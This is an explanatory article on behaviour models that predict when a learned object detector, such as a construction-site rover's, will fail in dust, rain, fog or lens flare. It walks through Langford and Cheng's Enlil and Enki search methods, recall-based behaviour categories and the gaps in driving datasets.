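# Behaviour models that predict when a learned perception component will fail in conditions missing from its training data

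## What is a behaviour model of a learned component?

A behaviour model is software that predicts how well a learned component, meaning software that acquired its behaviour from data, will perform under present conditions. The component is usually a neural network, a program of many layered numerical units whose settings an algorithm adjusts using examples. Self-driving cars and mobile robots rely on such networks to detect people and obstacles in camera images. A network may perform well in the weather found in its training examples but badly in dust, heavy rain or low sun. Its ordinary output may not reveal the failure, so a behaviour model is used to warn of it.

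Much of the vocabulary comes from a group at Michigan State University. Langford, Chan and colleagues (2023) present *MoDALAS*, a framework that lets a robot change its mode of operation when a behaviour model predicts failure. They use the term learning-enabled component for any software component whose behaviour training has refined or optimised, and learning-enabled system for any system with at least one such component. The distinction matters in practice because a rover can slow down in a dust cloud, while its object detector can do nothing about the dust.

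That rover is their example. It drives around a construction site, records the progress of the work at different locations, and has to avoid people and vehicles on the way. Its learning-enabled component is an object detector, which takes a camera image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian". The images that trained the detector show mostly clear weather. Now a dump truck leaves the site and throws up dust between the rover and a worker. Without some check, the rover would go on using the detector exactly as before. (The group worked the scenario through on a one-fifth-scale vehicle in the laboratory; Covid-19 restrictions ruled out a full-scale experiment at a real site.)

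Training the detector on dusty images too helps up to a point, and tools for it exist. But Langford and colleagues argue that no amount of synthetic dust in the training set will enable the detector to find an obstacle that dust completely hides. Even a better detector will fail in some conditions, and extra training data do not enable the rover to recognise when it has entered them.

### Recall, precision and the missing answer

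Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that correspond to a real object. In an invented example, a set of test images contains 200 objects. In clear air the detector draws 180 boxes, of which 170 are right, so recall is 170/200 = 0.85 and precision is 170/180 = 0.94. In dust it draws 195 boxes, of which 156 are right. It misses 14 more objects than in clear air and draws 29 more false boxes, so recall falls to 156/200 = 0.78 and precision to 156/195 = 0.80.

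For a vehicle working among people, missed objects are normally a greater worry than phantoms, because missing a worker leads to a collision rather than a needless stop. Langford's doctoral dissertation, *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2022), lists both recall and precision among the measures a developer may choose for a behaviour model. The rover's model uses only recall, so the 29 phantoms in the invented case would not affect its prediction.

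Both measures require knowing *y*, the list of objects that are really in an image *x*. People have marked these objects in the test images, but nobody does this on the construction site. The rover has only *x* and *f*(*x*), the boxes that the detector *f* draws, and there is no box for a worker the detector missed.

A behaviour model *g* estimates how well *f* will do on the same image *x*, without using *y*. In the rover, *g* is a separate neural network that takes only the camera image as input, so it does not use *f*(*x*) either. It outputs a prediction of the detector's performance and a description of the adverse condition in the image, such as the density and intensity of the dust. Langford and colleagues call this description the perceived context.

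What makes this possible is that the right answers are available earlier, at design time. Developers take marked images, lay a simulated dust cloud over them, run the detector on the clean and the dusty versions, and count what it finds in each. Each particular setting of the simulated environment is an operating context; for rain, Langford specifies one by the angle, density and intensity of the rainfall and a random seed. If *R*(clear) is the recall on the unaltered images and *R*(*k*) the recall on the same images under context *k*, the damage done by *k* is

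δ(*k*) = *R*(clear) − *R*(*k*).

The developers then train *g* to predict, from an altered image, the context and how much it degrades the detector's performance. They call their method for choosing contexts and training the network Enlil, and the resulting behaviour model a behaviour oracle. The detector's training data still contains no dust, but the behaviour model has been trained on simulated dust and its recorded effect on the detector.

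A behaviour model is therefore specific to one detector. If the developers retrain or replace *f*, the old record of its failures no longer describes the component on the rover, and they need to check or rebuild *g*.

### Three bands of performance

The rover's behaviour model predicts a behaviour category, which is a band of performance, rather than a recall figure. Langford and colleagues define three categories: "little impact" for a fall in recall of less than 5%, "degraded" for a fall of at least 5% but less than 10%, and "compromised" for a fall of 10% or more. The number of categories depends partly on how many different responses the system needs. Here the rover can carry on, slow down and keep a wider distance, or stop. The developer sets the thresholds, and 5% and 10% are not natural or general cut-offs.

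In the invented dust cloud, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.78, so the detector is "degraded". The definition's fall of 5% could mean five percentage points, as from 0.85 to 0.80, or 5% of the clear-air value, as from 0.85 to about 0.81. The article does not specify which, and neither does the dissertation, which repeats the definition. The symbol δ and the phrase "change in recall" suggest a difference in percentage points. The formula above uses that interpretation, but it is an inference from the notation.

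The band can depend on whether the fall in recall is measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the original recall. For example, a detector that finds 170 of 200 objects in clear air has a recall of 0.85. If it later finds 156, recall has fallen by 7 points, or 8.2%, and both figures lie in the middle band, "degraded". If it finds 152, recall has fallen to 0.76. That is a fall of 9 points, which is "degraded", or 10.6%, which is "compromised". The rover would slow down under the first measure and halt under the second.

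| Behaviour category | Fall in recall | Objects found, if the fall is in points | Objects found, if the fall is relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little impact | under 5% | 161 to 170 | 162 to 170 |
| Degraded | 5% to under 10% | 151 to 160 | 154 to 161 |
| Compromised | 10% or more | 150 or fewer | 153 or fewer |

The readings disagree only when the detector finds 151, 152, 153 or 161 objects, so the ambiguity is small here. It is larger when the detector's clear-weather recall is lower. One detector in Langford's experiments found 88% of all objects in unaltered street images but only 70% of pedestrians and cyclists. A relative fall of 10% is 8.8 percentage points for all objects and 7 for pedestrians and cyclists. Anyone who wants to reproduce the categories, or compare them with another group's, must first settle which reading applies.

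There are two further things that the label "degraded" does not tell the rover, and both are easy to overlook.

The label describes a condition rather than a single image. The developers compute the fall in recall over a set of images under the same dust, then attach the resulting category to that dust. When *g* returns "degraded" for the frame with the worker in it, the detector may well find the worker, since in the invented case it still finds 156 of 200 objects. It can also miss the worker when *g* returns "little impact", because even in clear air it misses 30 of the 200. Because the category measures the change from the clear-weather baseline, a poor detector that dust makes no worse would get the best category. Langford also gives a more general form that applies the thresholds to recall itself, so a detector that was weak from the start could not pass.

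Overall recall can also hide a loss where it matters most. Suppose 20 of the 200 objects are workers, and the detector finds 18 of them in clear air. If a dust cloud obscures six of those 18 and nothing else, recall for workers drops from 0.90 to 0.60, but overall recall drops only from 0.85 to 0.82, which is "little impact" on either reading. The rover's three bands have no separate threshold for workers. Langford's experiments with street images do have one for pedestrians. They classify a context as "expected object misdetection" if overall recall falls by more than 5%, as "expected pedestrian misdetection" if recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%, and as "expected successful detection" otherwise.

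### Known and unknown unknowns

A behaviour model of this kind covers conditions its developers thought of when building it. Langford and colleagues call these known unknowns: developers can describe the condition but can't say beforehand how it will affect the component. They give the example of fog. Developers can add fog to a photograph with image-processing software, but they have to test the detector to learn whether a given density will make it miss a cyclist. The rover's model covers rainfall, dust clouds and lens flares (bright light that obscures part of the image).

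An unknown unknown is a condition that nobody thought to describe or simulate. Wet cement splashed across the rover's lens could be one. The behaviour model would still return a prediction, because the final layer of the network Langford describes has one output for each behaviour category and no output for "none of these". The prediction might be right if the cement resembles a large raindrop closely enough, but no test supports it, and the rover cannot distinguish it from a prediction about dust.

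The boundary moves when developers add a simulation. Once somebody has thought of cement, they can draw it onto images, measure how much the detector's performance drops and extend the behaviour model, which makes cement a known unknown. How well this works depends on whether simulated cement looks enough like the real thing. The phrase "conditions missing from its training data" therefore refers to the detector's training data, since the behaviour model's data does include these conditions.

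### An unusual image and a failing detector

A behaviour model predicts how much worse a learned component will perform in conditions missing from its training data. A novelty detector only flags images unlike the training data, and the two often give different results.

In Langford's images, light simulated rain changes a street scene, but the detector still finds both a car and a cyclist. In heavier rain, it misses the cyclist. Both levels of rain are unfamiliar to a detector trained mostly in clear weather. Langford also added random lens flares to street images from KITTI, a public collection of photographs taken from a moving car. Nearly nine in ten flares left the detector in the "expected successful detection" category, so a monitor that stopped the vehicle for every unfamiliar flare would usually stop it unnecessarily. Only about one in twenty random rainfalls left the detector in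 that category.

Conversely, the detector can fail on an ordinary image. For example, it may miss a worker half hidden behind a stack of pallets on a clear day. A novelty detector has nothing unusual to flag in that image. The rover's behaviour model has no basis for predicting the miss either, because it learned to grade the effects of rain, dust and flare, not the difficulty of the scene.

According to Langford and colleagues, methods that look for inputs outside the training distribution assess confidence in a network's output, whereas a behaviour oracle predicts a measure the developer chooses, such as a particular degree of lost recall. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a learned component's performance from a description of the situation rather than an image. Its worked example is a pedestrian detector in eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day.

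### From test oracles to behaviour oracles

The word "oracle" comes from software testing. A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones, and the test oracle is the source of the correct results. For a payroll program, that may be a table of correct salaries. Often no such source is available, which testers call the oracle problem. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) gives machine-learning components as an example of systems whose correct output is not readily known.

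*Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* (2023) distinguishes between implicit, specified and derived test oracles. Implicit oracles rely on general knowledge of what counts as a failure, while specified oracles need a formal statement of the correct behaviour. Derived oracles separate correct from incorrect behaviour without the exact right output, for instance by using logs of earlier runs or other versions of the same program. A behaviour model is closest to a derived oracle, since developers build it from a record of how the component performed.

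The rover's behaviour oracle predicts how well the detector will perform from the input alone, without seeing the detector's output. Langford and colleagues call it "analogous to a test oracle", but the analogy is loose because a test oracle judges output that the program has already produced. The behaviour oracle cannot establish that a particular set of boxes is wrong, only that the detector's boxes tend to miss more than usual in this sort of dust.

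The forecasting part comes from model inference, a technique for working out from examples how a program responds to its inputs. Model inference deduces the behaviour that a given input will produce, whereas ordinary testing looks for inputs that produce a certain behaviour. Neil Walkinshaw and co-workers used it to emulate software components by training a model on the inputs and outputs of a component under test, and the inferred model helped to generate better tests. In 2019 Bernhard Aichernig and colleagues described how to use deep neural networks to learn such models for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery.

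Langford and Cheng combined these strands in "Know What You Know" (2021) and applied them to learned components in conditions outside their training. According to Langford's dissertation, Enlil differs from Walkinshaw's work in three ways. It models how a whole system responds to its sensor data, whereas Walkinshaw modelled the direct inputs and outputs of a single software function. It searches for training examples that are as diverse as possible. It is also intended to find out how uncertain conditions affect deep neural networks, which the earlier work had not addressed.

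The purpose has perhaps changed more than the technique. Walkinshaw's inferred models helped people test software before its release, whereas a behaviour oracle runs on the machine alongside the learned component and processes every new camera image. *MoDALAS*, the October 2021 conference paper by Langford, Chan and colleagues that preceded the 2023 article, proposed that a system use run-time assessments of its learned components to decide when to adapt. The group has since worked on the surrounding software. *Anunnaki* (Langford, Zilberman and Cheng, 2024) presents a modular framework for coordinating learned components under uncertain conditions.

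## Why do training and validation data miss poor light and bad weather?

Developers train a detector on the images they have and usually test it on images from the same source. If both sets show mostly clear days, a good test score mainly reflects performance on clear days and is weak evidence of how the detector will perform at a construction site on a wet November evening.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants training data to be complete with respect to a system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which developers intend it to work. This means that the data set "sufficiently […] covers the entire space". *Filling the Gaps* (Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues, 2024) explains why data for drone cameras usually fall short of this, and much of its explanation also applies to cameras on the ground.

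### Rare weather and convenient recording days

Bad weather is missing partly because it is rare. BDD100K is a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images with weather labels. *CUBICS* uses it to study a recent object detector, YOLOv12, partly because its scenes are diverse. The 10,000 validation images contain 24,650 labelled people. Of these, 4,242 appear in clear daytime scenes, 375 in rain at night and only 22, fewer than one in a thousand, in fog at dawn or dusk. The foggy night scenes contain only one truck. If the 70,000 training images have the same mix, YOLOv12 learned what people look like in foggy twilight from about 150 examples.

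Decisions about when and where to record make rare conditions even rarer in the data. Rüter and colleagues write that flight data are expensive and that some situations are too dangerous to record, such as flying close to other aircraft, power lines or forest fires. The problem is milder on roads, but when a crew sensibly postpones a drive because of a snowstorm, the recordings won't include that snowstorm.

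People then choose among the images they have. Langford warns that manual selection is prone to cognitive bias, which can distort what a network learns even when developers include a known adverse condition. For instance, someone collecting examples of rain may pick images in which both the rain and the traffic are easy to see. Langford also names a scratched lens and the flare of a setting sun as cases that training and validation sets frequently lack.

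In experiments with KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, another collection of driving images, Langford assumes that the original images do not sufficiently cover conditions such as poor light, rain and fog. This assumption is reasonable for a method that adds these conditions artificially, but it can't be checked from the number of images alone. The Waymo detector was trained on 158,081 images, about 25 times as many as the 6,373 for the KITTI detector, but either set could contain few images of fog.

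### How conditions multiply

A developer who sets out to record every condition will soon run out of images. *CUBICS* divides an operational design domain into situations, each of which combines one value for every condition. If condition *i* has *n*ᵢ possible values, the number of situations is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ.

*CUBICS* points out that a realistic domain has dozens of conditions, such as weather and time of day. These combine into so many situations that many would have hardly any examples. Five kinds of weather and three times of day give 15 situations, and a lens that can be clean, wet or scratched raises the total to 45. Twenty conditions with only two values each give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, situations, more than ten for every image in BDD100K.

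Many conditions also vary by degrees. In Langford's simulation, a raindrop on the lens can be centred on any of the 465,750 pixels of a KITTI image, and its size and blur can vary too. Many drops make no difference to the network, so developers don't need an example of every one, but they don't know beforehand which ones matter. In one of Langford's runs, large drops near the middle of the image had the most varied effects.

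Rüter and colleagues study only one condition, the drone's altitude, so they don't have to cover combinations of conditions. This makes the effect of added training images easier to see. A working drone would have to cope with changes in altitude, light, weather and terrain together.

### Validation data with the same gaps

Developers normally hold back part of their images and test the detector on those. This test shows whether the detector has merely memorised its training examples, but it does not reveal a weakness in fog if none of the images contain fog.

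Langford's dissertation describes a small rover whose object detector was trained on 2,000 images of people and deer in a controlled test environment. On 500 validation images from the same environment, the detector found 94.8% of the objects, with a precision of 98.8%. If those 500 images contain no rain, these high scores don't measure how well the detector works in rain.

A network can also score well on held-back images by using shortcuts. Langford cites research in which networks relied on superficial details shared by the training and test images, so their high accuracy on the test images did not carry over to other images. Suppose every worker in a set of sunny photographs wears an orange vest. A detector that has learned to look for bright orange will do well on the held-back photographs but may fail at dusk, when the vests look grey.

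One remedy is to keep a whole condition out of training and test on it separately. Rüter and colleagues did this with PeopleOnGrass, a set of 2,900 drone images taken between 4 and 103 metres above the ground. They trained on images from lower altitudes and tested on 588 images taken from almost directly overhead at more than 70 metres. Such a test measures performance in the missing condition, but it requires real images of that condition, so developers who have never recorded fog cannot use it for fog.

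### How an average hides fog

Even when a validation set does contain bad weather, the overall score may not reflect it. The counts in *CUBICS* for YOLOv12 show this with real images:

| Condition | Persons found | Persons missed | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
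| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% | 10–44% |

Overall recall doesn't show whether the detector works in foggy twilight. The detector missed more than three quarters of the 22 people in those conditions, but overall recall would have been 65.4% if it had found all of them and 65.3% if it had found none.

The 65% recall on a clear day counts all marked persons equally, although *CUBICS* acknowledges that missing a distant, heavily hidden pedestrian is less critical than missing one who is close and fully visible. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a car would fail to detect somebody in its path.

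### What 22 people can establish

The last column of the table gives the range in which the detector's true recall probably lies. *CUBICS* models recall with a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. It starts with one imaginary person found and one missed, then adds the real counts. In foggy twilight the detector found 5 people and missed 17, which gives Beta(6, 18). The mean is 6/24, or 25%, and the middle 95% runs from about 10% to 44%.

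Twenty-two people are enough to show that recall was much lower than on clear days, but the loss could be anything from about 20 to 55 percentage points. *CUBICS* lists this situation among those where recall "appears adequate" but remains uncertain. That is hard to reconcile with an upper limit of 44% for recall, although the proposed response, to restrict use in such conditions or test more there, makes sense either way.

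Choosing one of the rover's behaviour categories takes far more evidence when the loss is mild than when it is severe. A fall of 20 points is already twice what "compromised" requires, so 22 people are enough to choose a category for foggy twilight. Even 375 people are not enough for rain at night. Recall at night in rain is 6.9 points below the clear daytime figure, which would count as "degraded", but the uncertainty runs from about 2 to 12 points and so covers all three categories.

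Narrowing the foggy estimate to within five percentage points would take about 290 people in fog. BDD100K has 22 such people per 10,000 images, so finding 290 would take about 130,000 images, more than the whole dataset contains. The detector missed the only truck on a foggy night, and the same calculation gives an interval from 1% to 84% for that case.

Even these intervals are too narrow if the people are not independent cases. Five pedestrians in one photograph stand in the same fog, so the detector may well miss them together. *CUBICS* similarly mentions that failures may cluster in circumstances its categories don't separate, such as dark clothing at night.

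Wrong weather labels can do more damage. Mislabelling 1% of the clear daytime people as foggy twilight would have added about 42 people to the 22 already in that group. If the perception component had found the usual 65% of those 42, apparent recall in foggy twilight would have risen from 23% to about 50%. *CUBICS* tested such errors by moving evidence from clear days into adverse conditions, and found that even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for foggy dawn.

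The counts also don't isolate the effect of fog, because the foggy images show different streets from the clear ones, and the people in them may be farther away or partly hidden behind cars. In simulation, developers can compare the same street with and without fog, but the fog is artificial.

### Retraining with the missing conditions

Developers can add the missing conditions to the training set, but real examples are scarce, so they often make artificial ones. Rüter and colleagues compared three types that EASA distinguishes: simple alterations of real images, composites of several real images, and images that a computer generates largely from scratch. For the altitude gap, they shrank low-altitude images so that the people in them appeared as small as they would from higher up. The types differed in usefulness, and alterations of real images seemed particularly promising.

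Other methods need examples of the missing conditions. A network can learn to turn a picture of a clear street into a snowy one, but Langford notes that it needs enough real pictures of snow to do so.

Langford tested retraining for poor light and raindrops with Enki, a tool that searches for simulated conditions with the most varied effects on a network. The simulated conditions were reduced brightness, reduced contrast, a drop of water on the lens, and all three together. Langford used two networks. One sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, into ten categories such as "deer" and "truck", and was right for 91% of the unaltered test images. The other was the KITTI object detector, which had a recall of 88%.

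Before any retraining, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 53 percentage points lower under Enki's brightness conditions than under random ones, and 18 points lower under its raindrop conditions. KITTI recall was also lower, by 6 points for brightness and 7 for raindrops. Most of the random conditions were fairly harmless, so a developer who tests a detector with a few random raindrops may conclude that rain is not much of a problem.

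Langford then trained new networks with the same structure. On each pass through the training images, the program altered about half of them, using conditions picked at random from those Enki had found. Further networks went through the same training with randomly generated conditions. To compare them, Langford gave each network a robustness score for every image *x*:

ψ(*x*) = 1 / max *D*(*P*(*x*), *P*(*x* + δ)).

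*P*(*x*) is the network's output for the unaltered image, and *P*(*x* + δ) is its output for the image under condition δ. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The formula uses the condition that changes the output most. If that condition produces a divergence of 0.5, the score is 2, and if retraining reduces the divergence to 0.25, the score rises to 4.

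The table gives the average lead of the networks retrained with Enki's conditions:

| Condition | CIFAR-10: lead over original | CIFAR-10: lead over random retraining | KITTI: lead over original | KITTI: lead over random retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.70 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| Contrast | 4.99 | 1.68 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| Raindrop | 2.93 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| All together | 2.67 | 0.45 | 5.76 | 1.51 |

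Adding the missing conditions helped in these experiments. Every difference favours retraining with Enki's conditions, and Langford's plots also show higher accuracy and recall on the altered test images with both random and Enki retraining.

It is harder to say how much this helped, because a lead of 1.42 in the robustness score can't be converted into a number of extra pedestrians found. The score compares a network's output with its own output in clear conditions, so a detector that misses the same cyclist in both can still score well. The score is also an inverse, so a few images with almost no disturbance can raise the average a great deal.

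The number of runs is also doubtful, because Langford reports at least ten trials for each experiment but the *t* statistics imply fewer. For a paired comparison, *t* is the mean difference divided by *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of pairs, so *n* can be calculated from the other values. For raindrops on KITTI, a mean of 1.19, a standard deviation of 0.24 and a *t* of 7.02 give two pairs. The other KITTI comparisons imply two to five pairs, and those on CIFAR-10 imply five to seven.

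The KITTI raindrop figures are also odd. Enki's network leads the original by 1.19 and the randomly retrained one by 2.38. If both comparisons use the same runs, retraining with random raindrops made the detector less robust, although Langford writes that random synthetic data improved robustness. Each comparison has only two pairs, so this row is weak evidence.

Langford's procedure applies the conditions Enki found to both the training and the test photographs. The retrained network was therefore tested on new scenes, but with some raindrops already used in training. Langford suggests varying the conditions slightly during training to keep a network from fitting them too closely, but left this out to compare the exact conditions each method had found. It is still unknown how the networks would perform with a different kind of drop or with real water.

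### Missing data and missing information

Brightness in these experiments can go down to zero, where the image is completely black and no amount of training will enable a network to find a car. At some point as brightness falls, the cause of failure changes from a lack of training data to a lack of information in the image itself.

Thick dust can remove information from an image, as darkness does. Suppose the rover's camera takes two identical images of a solid wall of dust, one with a worker behind it and one without. The detector uses only the image, so it must return the same boxes for both. If it correctly draws a box for the worker in the first image, it will also draw one in the second, where there is no worker.

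Statistics puts a limit on what any detector can do in such conditions. Let *h* be the share of images with a worker in which the detector reports one, and *a* the share of images without a worker in which it also reports one. Then

*h* − *a* ≤ *V*,

where *V* is the total variation distance, a measure of how distinguishable the two groups of images are. It is 1 if no image could belong to both groups and 0 if the groups are statistically identical. In clear air *V* is close to 1, so a detector can find 95% of workers with 1% false alarms. Behind solid dust *V* is 0. A detector that reported 90% of the hidden workers would then also report a worker in 90% of the empty scenes, and the rover would hardly move.

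Training can bring a detector closer to the limit set by the information in its images, but only a change in the images, such as thinner dust or another sensor, can raise that limit. Most bad weather lies between conditions where more training would fix the failures and conditions where it would not help. Light haze leaves plenty of information in the image, so a detector that fails there may have seen too little haze in training. As the haze thickens, extra training examples help less.

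The same limit applies to artificial training data. Langford advises leaving out any image in which a simulated raindrop completely covers the object, because training on it would teach the network to report an object that the image does not show. Rüter and colleagues likewise discarded images that became too pixelated when shrunk.

YOLOv12 could probably have detected at least some of the 17 people it missed in foggy twilight. Someone had labelled them, presumably because they were visible, so the images held at least some information about them. Anyone the fog hid completely would not have been labelled, and so would not have counted as a miss. Measured recall in real fog can therefore be too high. Simulated dust avoids this problem because the labels were made before the dust was added, so a worker hidden by the dust still counts as missed.

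## How is a behaviour model built for conditions the component never met?

To build the rover's behaviour model, the developers have to find out which kinds of dust and rain make the detector fail, and then train a second network to recognise them in an image. Langford and Cheng's method, Enlil, does both. It tests the detector while it searches for these conditions, because each result influences which conditions it tries next.

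### What the developers supply

Enlil relies on the developers to describe rain and define what counts as a serious failure. They do this with an operating specification, a behaviour specification, a set of behaviour categories and an evaluation procedure.

The operating specification lists the parameters of a condition and the values that each may take. Langford's example for rainfall has four:

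| Parameter | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Angle | π/4 to 3π/4 radians (45° to 135°) |
| Density | 0 to 1 |
| Intensity | 0 to 1 |
| Seed | 0 to 100 |

The seed is a starting number for the program's random choices. Two contexts that differ only in their seed have equally heavy rain, with the streaks in different places. Other conditions need different parameters. In Langford's street experiments, fog has two, a raindrop on the lens has four, and a lens flare has seven, including the position of the light and the width of its halo.

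One choice of value for every parameter makes an operating context, *g*. The simulation program *T* applies it to a clear photograph *x* and produces the altered photograph

*x*′ = *T*(*g*, *x*).

The behaviour specification lists the measures that Enlil should record, which here are precision and recall. Developers can add measures of the whole vehicle's performance if they have a way to score it.

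Enlil uses those measures to assign each context a behaviour category. The street experiments use the three categories described earlier. Enlil checks recall for all objects first, and only a context that passes can be labelled "expected pedestrian misdetection".

The KITTI detector's recall in clear weather was 88% for all objects and 70% for pedestrians and cyclists. Permitted falls of 5 and 1 percentage points set the thresholds at 83% and 69%. Rain that lowers recall to 85% and 66% is then classed as "expected pedestrian misdetection", because only the second figure is below its threshold. Rain that lowers recall to 80% and 50% is classed as "expected object misdetection", although it is far worse for pedestrians, because the all-object threshold is checked first. A car that should respond differently when pedestrians are at risk would need another category, or the pedestrian threshold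 would have to be checked first.

The evaluation procedure is the program that tests one context. It alters every photograph in a labelled sample with the same parameter values, then counts the detector's right and wrong detections for each type of object. With a sample of 500 photographs, testing 1,000 contexts takes 500,000 runs of the detector, so developers have a good reason to choose contexts carefully.

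Langford is inconsistent about which images to use, specifying training images in the description of the method but validation images in the description of the experiments. Validation images seem better, because a detector often does unusually well on the images it was trained on, and rain may affect its performance on those differently than on new ones.

### How the search works

Enlil's search is a variant of the one in Enki, the tool used in the retraining experiments. Both use an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a group of candidate solutions by repeatedly choosing some, combining them and making small random changes.

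Here each candidate is an operating context, and its genome is the list of its parameter values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, a raindrop's genome might list horizontal position, vertical position, radius and blur. One parent is (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2), a small drop in the middle of the picture, and the other is (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6), a large drop in a corner. The algorithm picks a random point in the list and joins the start of one parent to the end of the other. If it cuts after the second number, the child is (0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6), a large drop in the middle. The algorithm may then raise or lower some of the numbers. In Enki's experiments, each number had a 14% chance of changing, by up to 20% of its range.

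Enki uses novelty search, which favours candidates that differ from those already found. Most evolutionary algorithms instead favour candidates that score best on some goal. If that goal were the lowest recall, the search would soon produce very dark or completely covered images and keep producing them. A behaviour model trained on those images would learn little about where failure begins.

For each context Enki records a list of numbers, **p**, that describes how the component behaved. It then compares this list with those of the contexts in an archive, *P*:

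novelty(**p**) = the mean distance from **p** to its *k* nearest neighbours in *P*.

In the experiments, *k* was 3. Suppose that recall is the only measure and the archive holds four raindrops, with recalls of 0.88, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.60. A new drop that gives a recall of 0.87 has distances of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 to its three nearest neighbours, so its novelty is about 0.013. A second new drop that gives a recall of 0.40 has distances of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.46, so its novelty is 0.37. Enki ranks the second drop higher, even if it looks almost the same as one in the archive.

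This is how Enki can find two nearly identical raindrops, only one of which hides a car. If Enki scored novelty by appearance, it would rate the two as similar and probably discard one.

In each generation, Enki tests the current group of contexts and archives any whose novelty exceeds a set threshold. When the archive is full, it removes the contexts that add least to the variety. To choose parents, it compares three candidates at a time and favours the most novel. Each search in the experiments ran for 50 generations with groups of 10, so it tested roughly 500 contexts to fill an archive of 50.

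Enlil changes the scoring because a behaviour model needs to recognise every sort of rain that leads to the same result. A detector might miss cyclists in a few thick streaks and also in many thin ones, and both kinds of rain should get the same label. Enlil therefore runs a search for each behaviour category and discards any candidate outside it. It also adds the weather parameters to **p**, so that two contexts can count as different because of their angle or density as well as their effect.

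Enki thus looks for different effects, however similar the weather may appear. Enlil looks for different weather with the same category of effect.

### Why random weather gives a lopsided training set

The simplest alternative is to draw every parameter at random. If 2% of the permitted contexts make a detector fail, a thousand random contexts will contain about 20 failures, though chance could easily make it 12 or 28. A network trained on 20 failures and 980 harmless cases can be right 98% of the time by never predicting failure.

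To collect *m* examples of a category that makes up a share *p* of all contexts, developers need about *m*/*p* random draws. If the component fails in 2% of contexts, collecting 400 failures takes about 20,000 draws, and most of the other 19,600 add little.

Lens flares on the Waymo images come close to this example. In Langford's largest random sample of flares, object misdetection, pedestrian misdetection and successful detection occurred in a ratio of 1 : 8 : 50, so only 1.7% of flares led to "expected object misdetection". The next table compares both methods for a training set of 1,200 contexts, with 400 in each category, and gives its ratios in the same order. The number of random contexts is projected from the sample.

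| Images | Condition | Ratio in random sample | Random contexts needed | Contexts Enlil generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Fog | 19 : 1 : 6 | 15,285 | 1,691 |
| KITTI | Lens flare | 1 : 1 : 13 | 6,286 | 1,431 |
| KITTI | Raindrop | 1 : 1 : 4 | 2,712 | 1,428 |
| KITTI | Rainfall | 19 : 1 : 1 | 8,581 | 1,581 |
| Waymo | Fog | 6 : 2 : 1 | 3,650 | 1,437 |
| Waymo | Lens flare | 1 : 8 : 50 | 24,233 | 1,409 |
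| Waymo | Raindrop | 1 : 3 : 16 | 8,103 | 1,421 |
| Waymo | Rainfall | 9 : 1 : 1 | 4,362 | 1,473 |

Enlil needed between about half and one seventeenth as many contexts. In rainfall, harmless contexts are rarer than failures, so random sampling would give the network too few examples of rain in which the detector still works.

Enlil needs fewer tests than random sampling because it uses the results of earlier ones. If a large flare in the upper left makes the detector fail, a slightly larger or lower one probably will too. Once Enlil has found one flare that causes a failure, it can generate others by changing that flare slightly, whereas each random draw still has only a 1.7% chance of causing a failure.

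Before that, Enlil has no such advantage. If 2% of contexts fail, a starting group of 10 has an 18% chance of containing a failure. If it contains none, removing candidates from the wrong category leaves the search with no candidates. The published algorithm doesn't specify what happens then, though drawing a new group would be an obvious remedy. If failures were much rarer, such as one context in 100,000, most of the work would go into finding the first one. The method would also work poorly if failures were isolated from each other, since small changes to one would not lead to another.

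The table also shows that Enlil generated 1,409 contexts for Waymo flares and kept 1,200, so it discarded at most 209. This wasted very few contexts but left the algorithm little to choose from. The archived contexts may be varied because the search covered a wide range, but they can't be the best of a large selection.

For the table row with a ratio of 19 : 1 : 6, the *m*/*p* rule gives about 10,400 random contexts of fog, but the reported figure is 15,285. The two smaller KITTI fog samples have similar mismatches, while the other rows fit the rule reasonably well. Enlil would need far fewer contexts on either figure.

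Each trial of the search took about an hour longer than random sampling on a single workstation, presumably compared with an unbalanced random set of the same size. Developers spend this extra time only once per detector and condition, so it is unlikely to decide which method they use. The resulting oracles were often much better, especially with small training sets.

A balanced set makes failure look much more common than it is. If 20 of 1,000 contexts fail, an oracle that classifies 90% of failing and 90% of harmless contexts correctly will give 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones. Developers can adjust the oracle's output for the true frequency of failure if they know it. Random sampling doesn't supply that frequency either, because it draws a rain density of 0.9 as often as one of 0.1, and those densities aren't equally common in real rain. The ratios in the table also depend on the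 ranges in the operating specification. If the developers allowed only light rain, most of the rainfall contexts might be harmless.

### Neuron coverage and raindrops

Some tools choose test images by neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that become active at least once during a test. Most units in the networks Langford used output either zero or a positive number, and they count as active when the output is positive. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers check how much of a program their tests have run. Code that no test has run could contain any error, so by analogy it seems sensible to look for images that activate units no earlier image has activated. DeepTest, a tool for testing the networks in self-driving cars, works this way.

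Coverage was almost useless for raindrops, and Langford found no strong correlation between it and the number of errors. A drop hides only a small part of the image, and the rest of the scene still activates units throughout the network. Coverage also accumulates over all the test images, and another image will often activate a unit that one image doesn't. Coverage was therefore nearly the same for every raindrop, and a drop over a cyclist can have the same coverage as one over a patch of sky.

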